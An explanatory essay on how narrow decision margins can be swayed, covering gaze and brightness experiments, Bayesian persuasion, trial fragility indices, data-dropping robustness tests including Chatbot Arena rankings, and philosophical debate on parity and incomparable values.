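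Brightness had more influence than preference when the display lasted less than 200 milliseconds. Preference had more influence in longer displays, but brightness still had a measurable effect at 500 milliseconds. In some trials, the participant preferred one snack but the other was brighter. When those two snacks were at least seven places apart in the ranking, participants chose the one they preferred more than 70% of the time if the display lasted at least 300 milliseconds. When the snacks were ranked closer together, participants chose the brighter one at least 40% of the time at every duration.

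Milosavljevic and colleagues concluded that the bias is especially strong when preferences are weak. The bias in people's choices was stronger in that case, but the percentages don't show that brightness had a larger underlying effect on people with weak preferences. If 70% choose their favourite in one group and 60% in the other, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Brightness could have the same effect on the log-odds in both groups if strong preferences added 0.44 more than weak ones, which would be unsurprising. The researchers' analysis of variance had no interaction terms, so they did not test whether the effect of brightness depended on the strength of preference.

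In a second experiment, five participants had to keep a running count while choosing, adding one when a cross turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. Preference then took much longer to become dominant, and clearly did so only when the display lasted 1.5 seconds. When the same five people answered by pressing a key, preference became dominant at one second. The samples are tiny, but each person made a great many choices, so the estimates are precise for each participant but reveal little about how much shoppers in general differ.

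### Timing a moral choice

If the tally fluctuates, someone could influence a choice by picking when it has to be made. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* gives the example of a diner who has given up veal for moral reasons but is still tempted. Her eyes move between the veal and the chicken on the menu, and the waiter happens to ask for her order while she is looking at the veal. If he had asked a second or two later, she might have ordered the chicken.

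Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried to sway people's moral choices by controlling when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two answers on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for a total of 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for 250, the answers disappeared and the participant had to choose. The 20 participants chose the target 58.2% of the time. In a repeat, 21 people could also answer before the prompt, and they chose the target in 55.4% of prompted choices. None of the participants reported noticing any connection between the prompts and their eye movements.

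These percentages exclude trials that timed out because the participant had not looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) argued that excluding these trials could alone produce the effect. Someone who already favours the other answer may barely glance at the target, so the trial times out. The remaining trials therefore include too many people who favoured the target from the start. Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and found no effect on moral choices once they counted every trial. Pärnamets and colleagues still found an effect with every trial counted, but a smaller one, with 53.8% and 53.3% choosing the target.

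Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suggested that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had opinions too firm for a badly timed prompt to overcome. They repeated the experiment with 56 students and 36 moral questions, each of which had split a similar group of students between 40–60 and 60–40. Participants chose the target 62.7% of the time without time-outs and 52.3% with time-outs. The latter figure differs from chance in a simple test (p = 0.007), but only marginally in an analysis that allows for differences between people and questions (p = 0.087).

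In their data, about 24% of moral trials timed out and were excluded, and participants chose the target in only 20% of those. If the timing of the prompt had no effect and participants chose the target in half of all trials, they would still have chosen it in 59% of the trials that did not time out. Most of the apparent 12.7-point effect therefore comes from the exclusion, and about two points remain.

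The experiment is also weaker evidence about near ties than it seems, because a question can divide a group evenly even if everyone in it is sure of their answer. Participants were slightly more confident about the moral questions (5.6 on a seven-point scale) than about the filler questions (5.2), which Falandays and Spivey had not selected for disagreement. Their drift-diffusion simulation doesn't settle the matter either. Counting all trials, the simulated decider chose the target 57.8% of the time when the options had equal values and 55.5% when one was worth four times as much as the other. The simulation therefore predicts a slightly weaker effect for firm preferences, but the effect on the filler questions disappeared.

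### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment uses two options that save the same number of lives on average. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes by how many people die. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Among people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

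The two programmes are tied in expected lives saved, but people who dislike gambling with lives may still clearly prefer one of them. The closeness of the options accounts for part of the 50-point swing, but the wording also had a large effect on the log-odds of choosing the certain programme, which fell by about 2.2 between the two versions. If that programme had started with 95% support, the same shift would have reduced it to 68%. To find out whether framing has less effect as the gap between the options widens, an experimenter would have to vary how many people one of the programmes saves, which the original problem keeps fixed.

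### Options that are hard to compare

A shopper can find one product clearly better than another and still struggle to see it, if each product is better in some ways and worse in others. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that the ease of a comparison depends on a ratio. For options with several features, it is

|v(A) − v(B)| / Σ |βₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ)|

The numerator is the difference in total value. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences on each feature, weighted by βₖ, so advantages don't cancel disadvantages. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one, and it falls toward 0 as the tradeoffs grow.

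Suppose a buyer compares two suppliers on price and labour standards, weighted equally. If A scores 61 on both and B scores 60 on both, A leads by one point. The weighted differences also add up to one, so the ratio of the lead to that sum is 1. If A instead scores 95 on price and 45 on labour standards, while B scores 35 and 85, A leads by ten points, 70 to 60. But the weighted differences now add up to 50, so the ratio is only 0.2. The model predicts more mistakes in the second comparison, even though A's lead is ten times as large.

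Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on three large sets of choices: between goods with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. The experimenters had set the value of each good, so they could count mistakes in those choices. People made more than four times as many mistakes when the ratio was lowest as when it was highest. They were also more than four times as likely to contradict themselves when given the same problem again. People reported more uncertainty about choices with low ratios.

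In the model, a hard comparison between two options makes the choice noisy without favouring either. Adding a third option can bias the choice, which psychologists call a decoy effect. Suppose supplier B submits an extra bid with marks of 30 and 80, worse than its first bid on both. The buyer still finds it hard to compare A with either of B's bids, but can easily see that B's first bid beats its second. That clear win raises the buyer's estimate of B's first bid, and B may now get the contract.

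The way someone asks for a preference can have a similar influence. When Shubatt and Yang asked for a choice between a safer lottery and a riskier one, people tended to choose the safer one, but they put a higher value on the riskier one when asked how much money each was worth. This inconsistency disappeared when people valued each lottery as a chance of winning a prize instead of a sum of money. In the model, the inconsistency comes from how hard it is to compare each lottery with the scale people have to value it on.

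Sellers have a reason to make comparisons hard. Shubatt and Yang analysed a pricing game between firms whose products are worth the same to customers and have the same production cost. In this game, the firms choose to make their products dissimilar. Customers then find it harder to tell which is the better deal, so the firms can charge more.

Making a comparison harder makes people easier to sway only up to a point. Suppose A's lead falls from ten points to eight, and harder comparisons have a higher noise level t in the logistic curve. With t at 2 points, the rate of choosing A drops by 1.1 percentage points. With t at 10 points it drops by 4.1, but with t at 50 points it drops by only 1.0, because the choice is already close to a coin toss and two points are small compared with the noise. A moderately hard comparison is therefore the most vulnerable to a small change in price or quality.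 A decoy or a bright label may work differently, since it can affect how people compare the options rather than what the options are worth.

### Does thinking longer help?

People tend to spend more time on close choices, and one might hope that this protects them. In *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, Lee and Daunizeau (2021) model how people decide how much effort a choice deserves. A person starts with a quick and uncertain estimate of each option's value. They then choose an amount of effort, z, to maximize

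R × (expected confidence) − αz

where R is how much it matters to be confident and α is the cost of a unit of effort. Confidence is the probability that the chosen option really is the better one, given the person's current estimates.

In this model, effort makes each estimate more certain and also moves it up or down as the person recalls or notices more about the options. The person can't know in advance which way the estimates will move, but can expect the gap between them to grow. This expected growth is largest when the options start out equal. For example, suppose thinking shifts each estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Two options that started equal will end up 1.13 apart on average, whereas two that started 3 apart will end up 3.02 apart. More thought therefore helps mainly in close choices. Lee and Daunizeau treat changes of mind along the way as reassessment,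 not necessarily as error.

A wider gap makes the final choice harder to overturn. But in the model, new considerations are equally likely to favour either option. If a salesperson supplies them, they will mostly favour one side, and further thought will move the person's estimates in that direction. The person may end up confident whether the considerations were balanced or one-sided.

The drift-diffusion model gives a more exact answer, which depends on the kind of bias. A more careful person waits for stronger evidence, which the model represents by moving the barriers farther apart, for example from ±1 to ±2. In an exact tie, a head start of 0.2 for B then leaves A with 45% of choices instead of 40%, which halves the bias, but the choice takes about four times as long.

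When a bias lasts throughout a decision, its effect grows as the person takes longer to decide. Suppose two snacks both have a rating of 5, θ is 0.3, and one snack is so well lit that the person spends 60% of the time looking at it. With the barriers at ±1, they choose the well-lit snack about 67% of the time. With the barriers at ±2, they choose it about 80% of the time, because the extra evidence they wait for has the same bias as the evidence they already had. Milosavljevic and colleagues' participants relied more on their preferences when they had longer to look, but each display lasted at most 1.5 seconds. A shopper who looks at a shelf for a minute, with the same product lit up throughout, may not benefit similarly.

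## How little evidence can overturn a close verdict?

A court or a drug regulator usually has to give a verdict on the evidence it has, without waiting for more. A simple model of such a verdict compares a probability with a threshold. A civil court, for instance, finds for the claimant if the claim is more likely true than false, so its threshold is 0.5.

### The margin in log-odds

If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). New evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so on the log-odds scale a piece of evidence produces the same push whatever the court believed before. With a threshold of t, the margin is the absolute value of

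m = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

Suppose the court puts the probability of the claim at 0.51. The odds are 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, and the margin is 0.04. Evidence that favours the defendant by a ratio of just over 1.04 reverses the verdict. A detail in a witness's story would be enough if it had a 53% chance of appearing when the claim is false and a 50% chance when the claim is true.

At a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19 and the margin is 2.94. Overturning the verdict now takes evidence that favours the defendant by more than 19 to 1. A document would be enough if it had a 96% chance of existing if the claim is false and a 5% chance if it is true. Weak evidence could also be enough, but it would take about 74 independent details, each favouring the defendant by 1.04 to 1.

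The difference between the probability and the threshold is a poor guide to the margin. Moving from 0.51 to 0.50 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, while moving from 0.99 to 0.98 takes a ratio of 2.02. The margin also depends on where the threshold is. If a criminal court convicts only above 0.9 and thinks a defendant is 95% likely to be guilty, evidence with a ratio of just over 2.1 is enough for an acquittal.

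### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who controls which evidence a court receives can exploit a thin margin even if the court reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge convicts if the probability is at least 0.5, so without further evidence she acquits.

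The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he wants a conviction, and she updates her beliefs correctly.

An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. A defendant it points to is therefore guilty with probability 30/60, which is exactly 0.5. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

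The model assumes that the judge convicts when she is indifferent. If she acquitted instead, the prosecutor could design an investigation that implicates very slightly fewer innocent people, and he would still win almost 60% of the time.

He can't do better than 60% because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her prior, μ. If she convicts with frequency q, and only when the probability of guilt is at least t, those convictions alone contribute at least q × t to the average. So q × t can be no larger than μ, and the highest possible conviction rate is

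q = μ / t

for any prior below the threshold. The prosecutor reaches this limit by making the judge certain of innocence whenever she acquits, since any suspicion left over in those cases would be useless to him. With a threshold of 0.5, the rate is twice the prior.

| Prior probability of guilt | Margin for acquittal (log-odds) | Convictions per 100 if the truth always comes out | Convictions per 100 with the prosecutor's best investigation | Innocent people among them |
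|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.49 | 0.04 | 49 | 98 | 49 |

At a prior of 0.49, the judge would acquit everyone if she heard nothing more, but the prosecutor can get her to convict 98% of the time. A higher threshold protects innocent defendants much better. If the judge required a probability of 0.9 and the prior were 0.3, the prosecutor could get only 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about 3 of them wrongful.

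The investigation gives the judge information, but it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. At a prior of 0.3, she would be right about 70 out of 100 defendants if she acquitted everyone. After the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is again 70.

Whenever the judge convicts, she is also exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, apart from some unusual cases, the best investigation for the prosecutor leaves her in such a tie when her options are limited and she is still uncertain of the truth. If an investigation left her more convinced than a conviction requires, the prosecutor could have designed a less conclusive one that won more convictions. Because the judge is indifferent, any further evidence in the defendant's favour, such as testimony from an unexpected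 witness, would reverse the verdict. The prosecutor therefore needs full control over what the investigation can turn up.

The judge believes the prosecutor's results because the prosecutor has a duty to report them honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also show that a persuader who isn't committed to honest reporting can never gain more from a rational audience than one who is, so 60% is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve in the example.

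### Selecting what the decider sees

An ordinary change of mind and a steered one can look the same to the judge. If a new witness comes forward and the probability of guilt rises from 0.49 to 0.6, the judge should convict. If the prosecutor's investigation points to guilt, she should also convict, or at least has no reason not to. The difference is that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get a conviction, whereas nobody chose the witness for that purpose.

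It is less clear whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. Each conviction is justified, but only barely. Across all the cases, however, the prosecutor gains a lot while the judge gains nothing. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give an example of the same problem outside courts, in which a drug company chooses which animal tests to carry out first.

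The supplier who forwards only the best of five audits is a clearer case. Suppose the buyer accepts a factory if the probability that it treats its workers well is above 0.5, and currently puts that probability at 0.49. A good factory passes an audit 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, and the audits are independent. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and would raise the probability to 0.63.

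But even a bad factory has a 97% chance of passing at least one audit out of five. If the buyer knew that the supplier had ordered five audits and would forward any pass, the pass would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. The probability that the factory is good would rise to 0.498, and the buyer would still refuse. A buyer who doesn't know about the other four audits accepts the factory. The buyer could prevent this mistake by asking how many audits the supplier ordered.

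### The fragility index

Medical researchers can count how few patients separate a trial's verdict from the opposite one. The verdict is usually whether the result is statistically significant, meaning that the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.

Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, proposed the *fragility index* for trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a heart attack. For a significant result, they change patients in the group with fewer events from "no event" to "event", one at a time, until the p-value exceeds 0.05. The index is the number of patients changed.

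Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and 1 treated patient has a heart attack compared with 9 untreated ones. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing counts like these, gives a p-value of 0.018. If one more treated patient had a heart attack, the p-value would be 0.058 and the result would no longer be significant, so the index is 1.

Low fragility index values are common. A review of 166 anaesthesia and critical care trials in the *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2019) found a median index of 3, in trials with a median of 207 patients. Matics, Khan and colleagues (2017), in *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials*, found a median of 7 in 17 trials. In 41% of those trials, the number of dropouts equalled or exceeded the index. Knowing those patients' outcomes might have changed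 some of the verdicts, but only if most of the missing outcomes went against the treatment.

Critics object that the index adds little to the p-value. *Fragility Measures For Typical Cases* (2022) points out that the index is positive exactly when the p-value is below the threshold, and that the two rest on largely the same concept. The index mostly adds information about the size of the trial. For example, a trial with 1,000 patients per group, and 100 events in one group and 135 in the other, has the same p-value of 0.018 as the small trial above, but its index is 6 instead of 1. The evidence against the null hypothesis is about equally strong in both trials, but changing one patient's outcome affects the p-value less in the larger one.

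Reviews of published trials differ on how closely the fragility index correlates with sample size and the p-value. *The fragility index*, a review of head and neck cancer trials, found that the index had a correlation of 0.51 with sample size, 0.45 with the number of events and −0.37 with the p-value. Matics and colleagues found a strong negative correlation with the p-value but none with sample size, though 17 trials are too few to rule one out. The modest correlations don't show that the index contains independent information, because it is calculated from the same table of patients as the p-value.

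The cancer review defends the index by arguing that readers may trust all results with p-values below 0.05 equally. It found that 68% of the trials had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so many verdicts were fairly close to the threshold. Readers could learn this from the p-values alone, but a count of one patient may be easier to grasp than a p-value of 0.018.

It is also easy to read too much into a low index. The change from 0.018 to 0.058 in the small trial reverses the verdict, but it only somewhat weakens the evidence for the treatment. The index measures the distance to a conventional threshold and doesn't show that the treatment is ineffective.

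### Dropping a small share of the data

The fragility index applies to simple tables and is calculated by changing patients' recorded outcomes. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a more general test that removes observations instead of changing them. They look for the small share of the data whose removal most undermines a conclusion.

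A sample of 400 observations has more than a billion possible sets of four, so testing every set at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. The researchers instead estimate how much slightly reducing each observation's weight would change the result. They add up the largest effects in the direction that would overturn the conclusion, then remove the observations responsible and repeat the analysis. This search can miss a damaging set, but if the repeated analysis gives the opposite conclusion, the original conclusion is fragile.

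According to their approximation, dropping a share α of the data can overturn a conclusion when

Δ / σ ≤ T

Here Δ is the signal, which is how far the estimate has to move to overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion is that an effect is positive, Δ is the size of the estimated effect. The noise, σ, is the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of observations. It measures how much the influence of individual observations varies. T depends mainly on α. For α = 1%, T is about 0.027 if the influences follow a normal distribution, and at most about 0.1 whatever their distribution.

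The signal is the margin, and σ × T is the furthest that removing data can move the estimate. When observations vary a lot, some support the conclusion far more than average, so removing them moves the estimate a long way. A small effect in noisy data can therefore depend on a few observations, even if the data contain no errors or extreme outliers.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. Each observation has less influence in a larger sample, but 1% of the sample also contains more observations, and the two changes cancel out. Statistical significance does depend on sample size, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose an estimate from a million observations is 10 standard errors above zero. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01, which is below the 0.027 threshold. The estimate is highly significant, but removing the right 1% of the data would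 reverse its sign.

Broderick and colleagues tested published results in economics, including a study of Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In a survey of 23,741 people, insurance appeared to improve all seven measures of health, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. Dropping less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of the estimated effect for six of the seven measures. The estimate for "not in poor health" was 5.5 standard errors above zero, but removing 155 people (0.66%) made it slightly negative.

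The most fragile result concerned the number of days on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities. It lost significance when the researchers removed just 10 people, or 0.05% of the sample. The estimate only fell from 1.32 to 1.08 days, so the loss of significance had more to do with the threshold than with the effect of insurance. Reversing the estimate's sign required removing 73 people.

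In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimated effect on business profits from negative to positive. The original estimate (−4.55, with a standard error of 5.88) was already compatible with no effect, which makes the change of sign less alarming. More strikingly, removing 15 households produced a significant positive effect of 7.03. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

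These tests search for the worst possible set of observations to remove, which neither chance nor an honest researcher is likely to pick. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding fragile results, but they suggest more caution in applying them to somewhat different populations. A researcher who chooses which observations to exclude after seeing the results has more opportunity to steer the verdict, and when the analysis is fragile, very few exclusions can be enough.

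### Votes for language models

Rankings of language models can depend on even fewer observations. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user submits a prompt, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of one model beating another follows the logistic curve, where the lead is the difference between their scores.

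Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied Broderick and colleagues' method to 57,477 votes from a period when two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking. Removing two votes (0.003%) swapped the two leaders. In both votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model to one of the leaders. Such upsets strongly affect the scores because the ranking model assigns them a low probability. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, a later model, it predicted that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answer both times.

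The site also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap. Changing the set of models in first place in that ranking took 29 votes. The table compares the number of votes needed to change first place on several sites and benchmarks that use human judges.

| Source of votes | Total votes | Removed to change first place | Share | Removed under the cautious ranking |
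|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

Random deletions had much less effect. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other sites and benchmarks, the leader never changed. A few changes that all push in the same direction can alter a result that hundreds of random changes usually leave the same, as is also true of changes to the pixels of an image.

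The narrow gap at the top explains much of the ranking's fragility. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 more votes to change the leader. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the original votes, so the wider gap made the ranking less fragile but not robust by the researchers' 1% standard.

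MT-bench was the only language-model benchmark that met this standard. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions are the reason, but it also covers only six models, so the gap between the top two may be wider. Rankings based on human judgments were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on language models' judgments. The problem also occurs outside AI, as removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams.

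An outsider can add votes to a public ranking but normally can't delete them. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes among about 1.7 million changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

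## Is a hard choice between values always a near tie?

A decision has a margin only if both options can go on one scale. For some choices, this seems impossible. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but Raz and others argue that the choice isn't an exact tie, because a small improvement to one career would not settle it.

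### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. The legal career is now better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the musical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have put it ahead. Ruth Chang, the philosopher who named the argument, sets it out in *Hard Choices* along these lines:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
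2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, B could stand in for A in step 2, which would contradict step 3.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

Every step has to use the same standard, such as how good a career is for this person overall. Otherwise the raise might improve the legal career in a way that is irrelevant to the comparison with music.

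In terms of the simple model, A's lead over B is neither positive nor negative (step 1), and it isn't zero (step 4). No number meets all three conditions, so if the argument is sound, the decision's margin is undefined.

### Four explanations

The simplest reply is that one career is better and the person doesn't know which. Shubatt and Yang's work on hard comparisons makes this plausible. The person can easily see that a raise improves a legal career, because nothing else has changed, but it is much harder to see whether the improved career is better than a very different one. Steps 1 and 3 would then be understandable mistakes.

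Chang answers with cases in which a person's own judgement settles the matter. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to them. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, the cook can add more. There seems to be no hidden fact about which dessert tastes better to this person right now. The reply is less convincing for careers, since people can easily misjudge how much they would enjoy a life they haven't lived. Chang argues that accepting the premises requires only practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given the stakes.

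John Broome and others suggest that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. Similarly, there may be no determinate answer to whether one career is better than, worse than or equal to another. Espinoza points out in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't be used to distinguish this indeterminacy from a real failure of comparison. Vagueness also requires few new assumptions, because everyone already accepts that many words are vague.

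Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out options that are determinately neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. His argument relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, several philosophers have found counterexamples to this principle, which weakens Broome's case. Vagueness could still explain hard choices even if the principle is false. Chang objects that if the answer were merely indeterminate, a person could settle it arbitrarily and the choice would no longer be hard. A defender of vagueness could reply that a choice between two lives can be agonizing even if neither answer is wrong.

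Raz himself thinks the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and no other relation ranks them. This makes it hard to explain how anyone could rationally choose between them. Raz answers that there are good reasons for each option, and that wanting one can make it rational to take it. If a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, a person who wants the pear can rationally choose it. Chang replies that this either counts the desire twice or changes the question. If the desire was relevant from the start, the person had already considered it when judging the fruits incomparable. If it wasn't, including it creates a new comparison, in which the pear is better. Others avoid the problem by requiring only that a rational choice be no worse than the alternative, which is true of either fruit.

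Chang (2002) proposed a fourth relation in *The possibility of parity*. Two options are *on a par* if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Weights can only be greater, smaller or equal, but Chang sees no reason why values should work the same way, since they differ in quality as well as quantity. The sorbet is tart and refreshing, and the pie is sweet and comforting. The difference in how good they taste is greater than zero, but it doesn't favour either one.

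To show that such options are comparable, Chang considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A terrible sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable to him. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the terrible one to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. If one small step can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough grains does. Chang anticipated the objection, but the principle about small steps remains the weakest part of the case for parity.

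### From a boundary to a region

With vagueness, incomparability or parity, a small improvement to one option can leave the choice open. For example, suppose the purchasing agent is comparing supplier A, which scores 52 on price and 70 on labour standards, with supplier B, which scores 70 and 50. The company never decided exactly how much price should count, and any weight from 40% to 60% is acceptable. The agent treats a supplier as better only if it scores higher overall at every acceptable weight.

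With the weight at 40%, A leads by 62.8 to 58. At 60%, B leads by 62 to 59.2. Neither leads at both weights, so neither is better overall, and raising A's labour mark to 71 doesn't change that. A becomes better only if its labour mark rises above 77, and B becomes better only if A's mark falls below 62. When the weight was fixed at 50%, the two tied only if A's labour mark was exactly 68, whereas now neither is better overall anywhere from 62 to 77.

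Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that parity cannot be represented by giving each option a range of scores on one scale instead of a single score. Under some reasonable assumptions, two options can be on a par in such a model only if one's range lies strictly inside the other's. With three options on a par, the ranges are nested, so anything better than the options with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the third. But suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A blend of any two could be better than either of its ingredients without being better than the third juice. If so, the open region is not just a margin of error around a score.

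In an exact tie, a supplier can make its offer the better one by adding a free pen. Inside the region, both offers remain acceptable even with the pen. The agent still has to sign one contract, so it chooses by some rule or habit, such as taking the first offer on the list or the more familiar name. A supplier who knows that rule or habit can exploit it without improving the offer.

### Picking and choosing

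In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing* from *picking*. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they decide for reasons, and their preferences determine which option they take. People pick when they take one option without preferring it to the others. A typical case is a shopper taking a soup tin from a supermarket shelf of identical ones. The shopper has no reason to prefer any of the tins, but companies still pay to have their products in conspicuous places.

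In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from following a hunch and from holding a lottery, such as a coin toss. The difference from a coin toss matters here because a seller can influence which tin a shopper picks but not how a fair coin lands.

Chang thinks picking is the right response only when options are equally good. The table also shows what a small improvement would do in each case.

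| How A and B relate | Response, according to Chang | Usual effect of a small improvement to A |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Pick either one | A becomes better |
| On a par | Commit to one or drift into one | They remain on a par |
| Incomparable | "Plump" for one, without the guidance of reason | They remain incomparable |

A person drifts into a legal career if they take it because it is the easiest path or will please their parents, without committing to it. A person who commits puts their will behind some feature of the career, such as financial security. Chang believes this act creates a new reason, which can make law the better choice for that person.

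A recruiter who wants a graduate to drift into law can shorten the application form and phone the graduate's parents. Neither step makes law a better career. The case is harder to classify if the recruiter instead arranges a stirring ceremony at which the graduate commits to the profession. On Chang's view, committing gives the graduate a genuine reason to be a lawyer, so it would be wrong to say that they chose law for no good reason. But that reason did not exist until they committed, and the ceremony that prompted them to commit was not evidence in favour of law.

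### The money pump

Someone who may choose either way inside a region can end up worse off through a series of acceptable choices. Suppose the purchasing agent has a contract with A at a labour mark of 70 and switches to B, which is acceptable. A then offers a new contract with worse conditions and a labour mark of 65. That is still between 62 and 77, so switching back is acceptable too, but the new contract is worse than the first at every weight the company allows. A then offers to restore the original terms for a small fee. The agent pays because the original contract is better, and ends up with the contract it started with and less money. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because the seller can repeat the cycle.

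The pump wouldn't work if A and B were exactly equal, because the worse contract with A would also be worse than B, and the agent would refuse it.

The region makes the loss possible, but the agent could have kept its contract instead of making either of the first two switches. The seller therefore needs an agent whose habits favour switching, perhaps one that likes to try new suppliers.

Chang replies that earlier choices limit later ones. Someone who gave up A for B may no longer trade B for a worse version of A, though a person with a different history could. The purchasing agent would only have to remember the terms it gave up and refuse anything worse. Broome similarly holds that a person who chooses law over a musical career has also chosen it over every worse musical career. They may change their mind later if they disown the first decision, but they cannot sensibly endorse both.

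Another reply is that a career needs sustained effort, so a person who keeps switching gets little of what made either career attractive, but this works less well for desserts. Chang's idea of commitment doesn't block the money pump by itself either, because *Hard Choices* allows a person to drop a commitment a moment after making it. The limit set by past choices has to block it.

This limit may seem like an arbitrary addition designed to avoid the pump. Chang makes that objection to a similar rule proposed by Joshua Gert, but considers her own limit part of what it means to value two options as on a par. In practice, the limit also depends on someone remembering the earlier choices. If a different employee handles each switch, or A submits its second offer under another company name, nobody may notice that the company gave up better terms earlier.

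### When people can ask for a coin toss

Experiments usually force people to choose, which hides any indifference. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, let people express it. They asked 113 people to pick the longer of two lines, and paid them more for a longer line. One line was always 240 pixels long, and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Participants judged each of 12 pairs ten times. In half the trials they had to choose a line, and in the other half they could also let the computer toss a coin.

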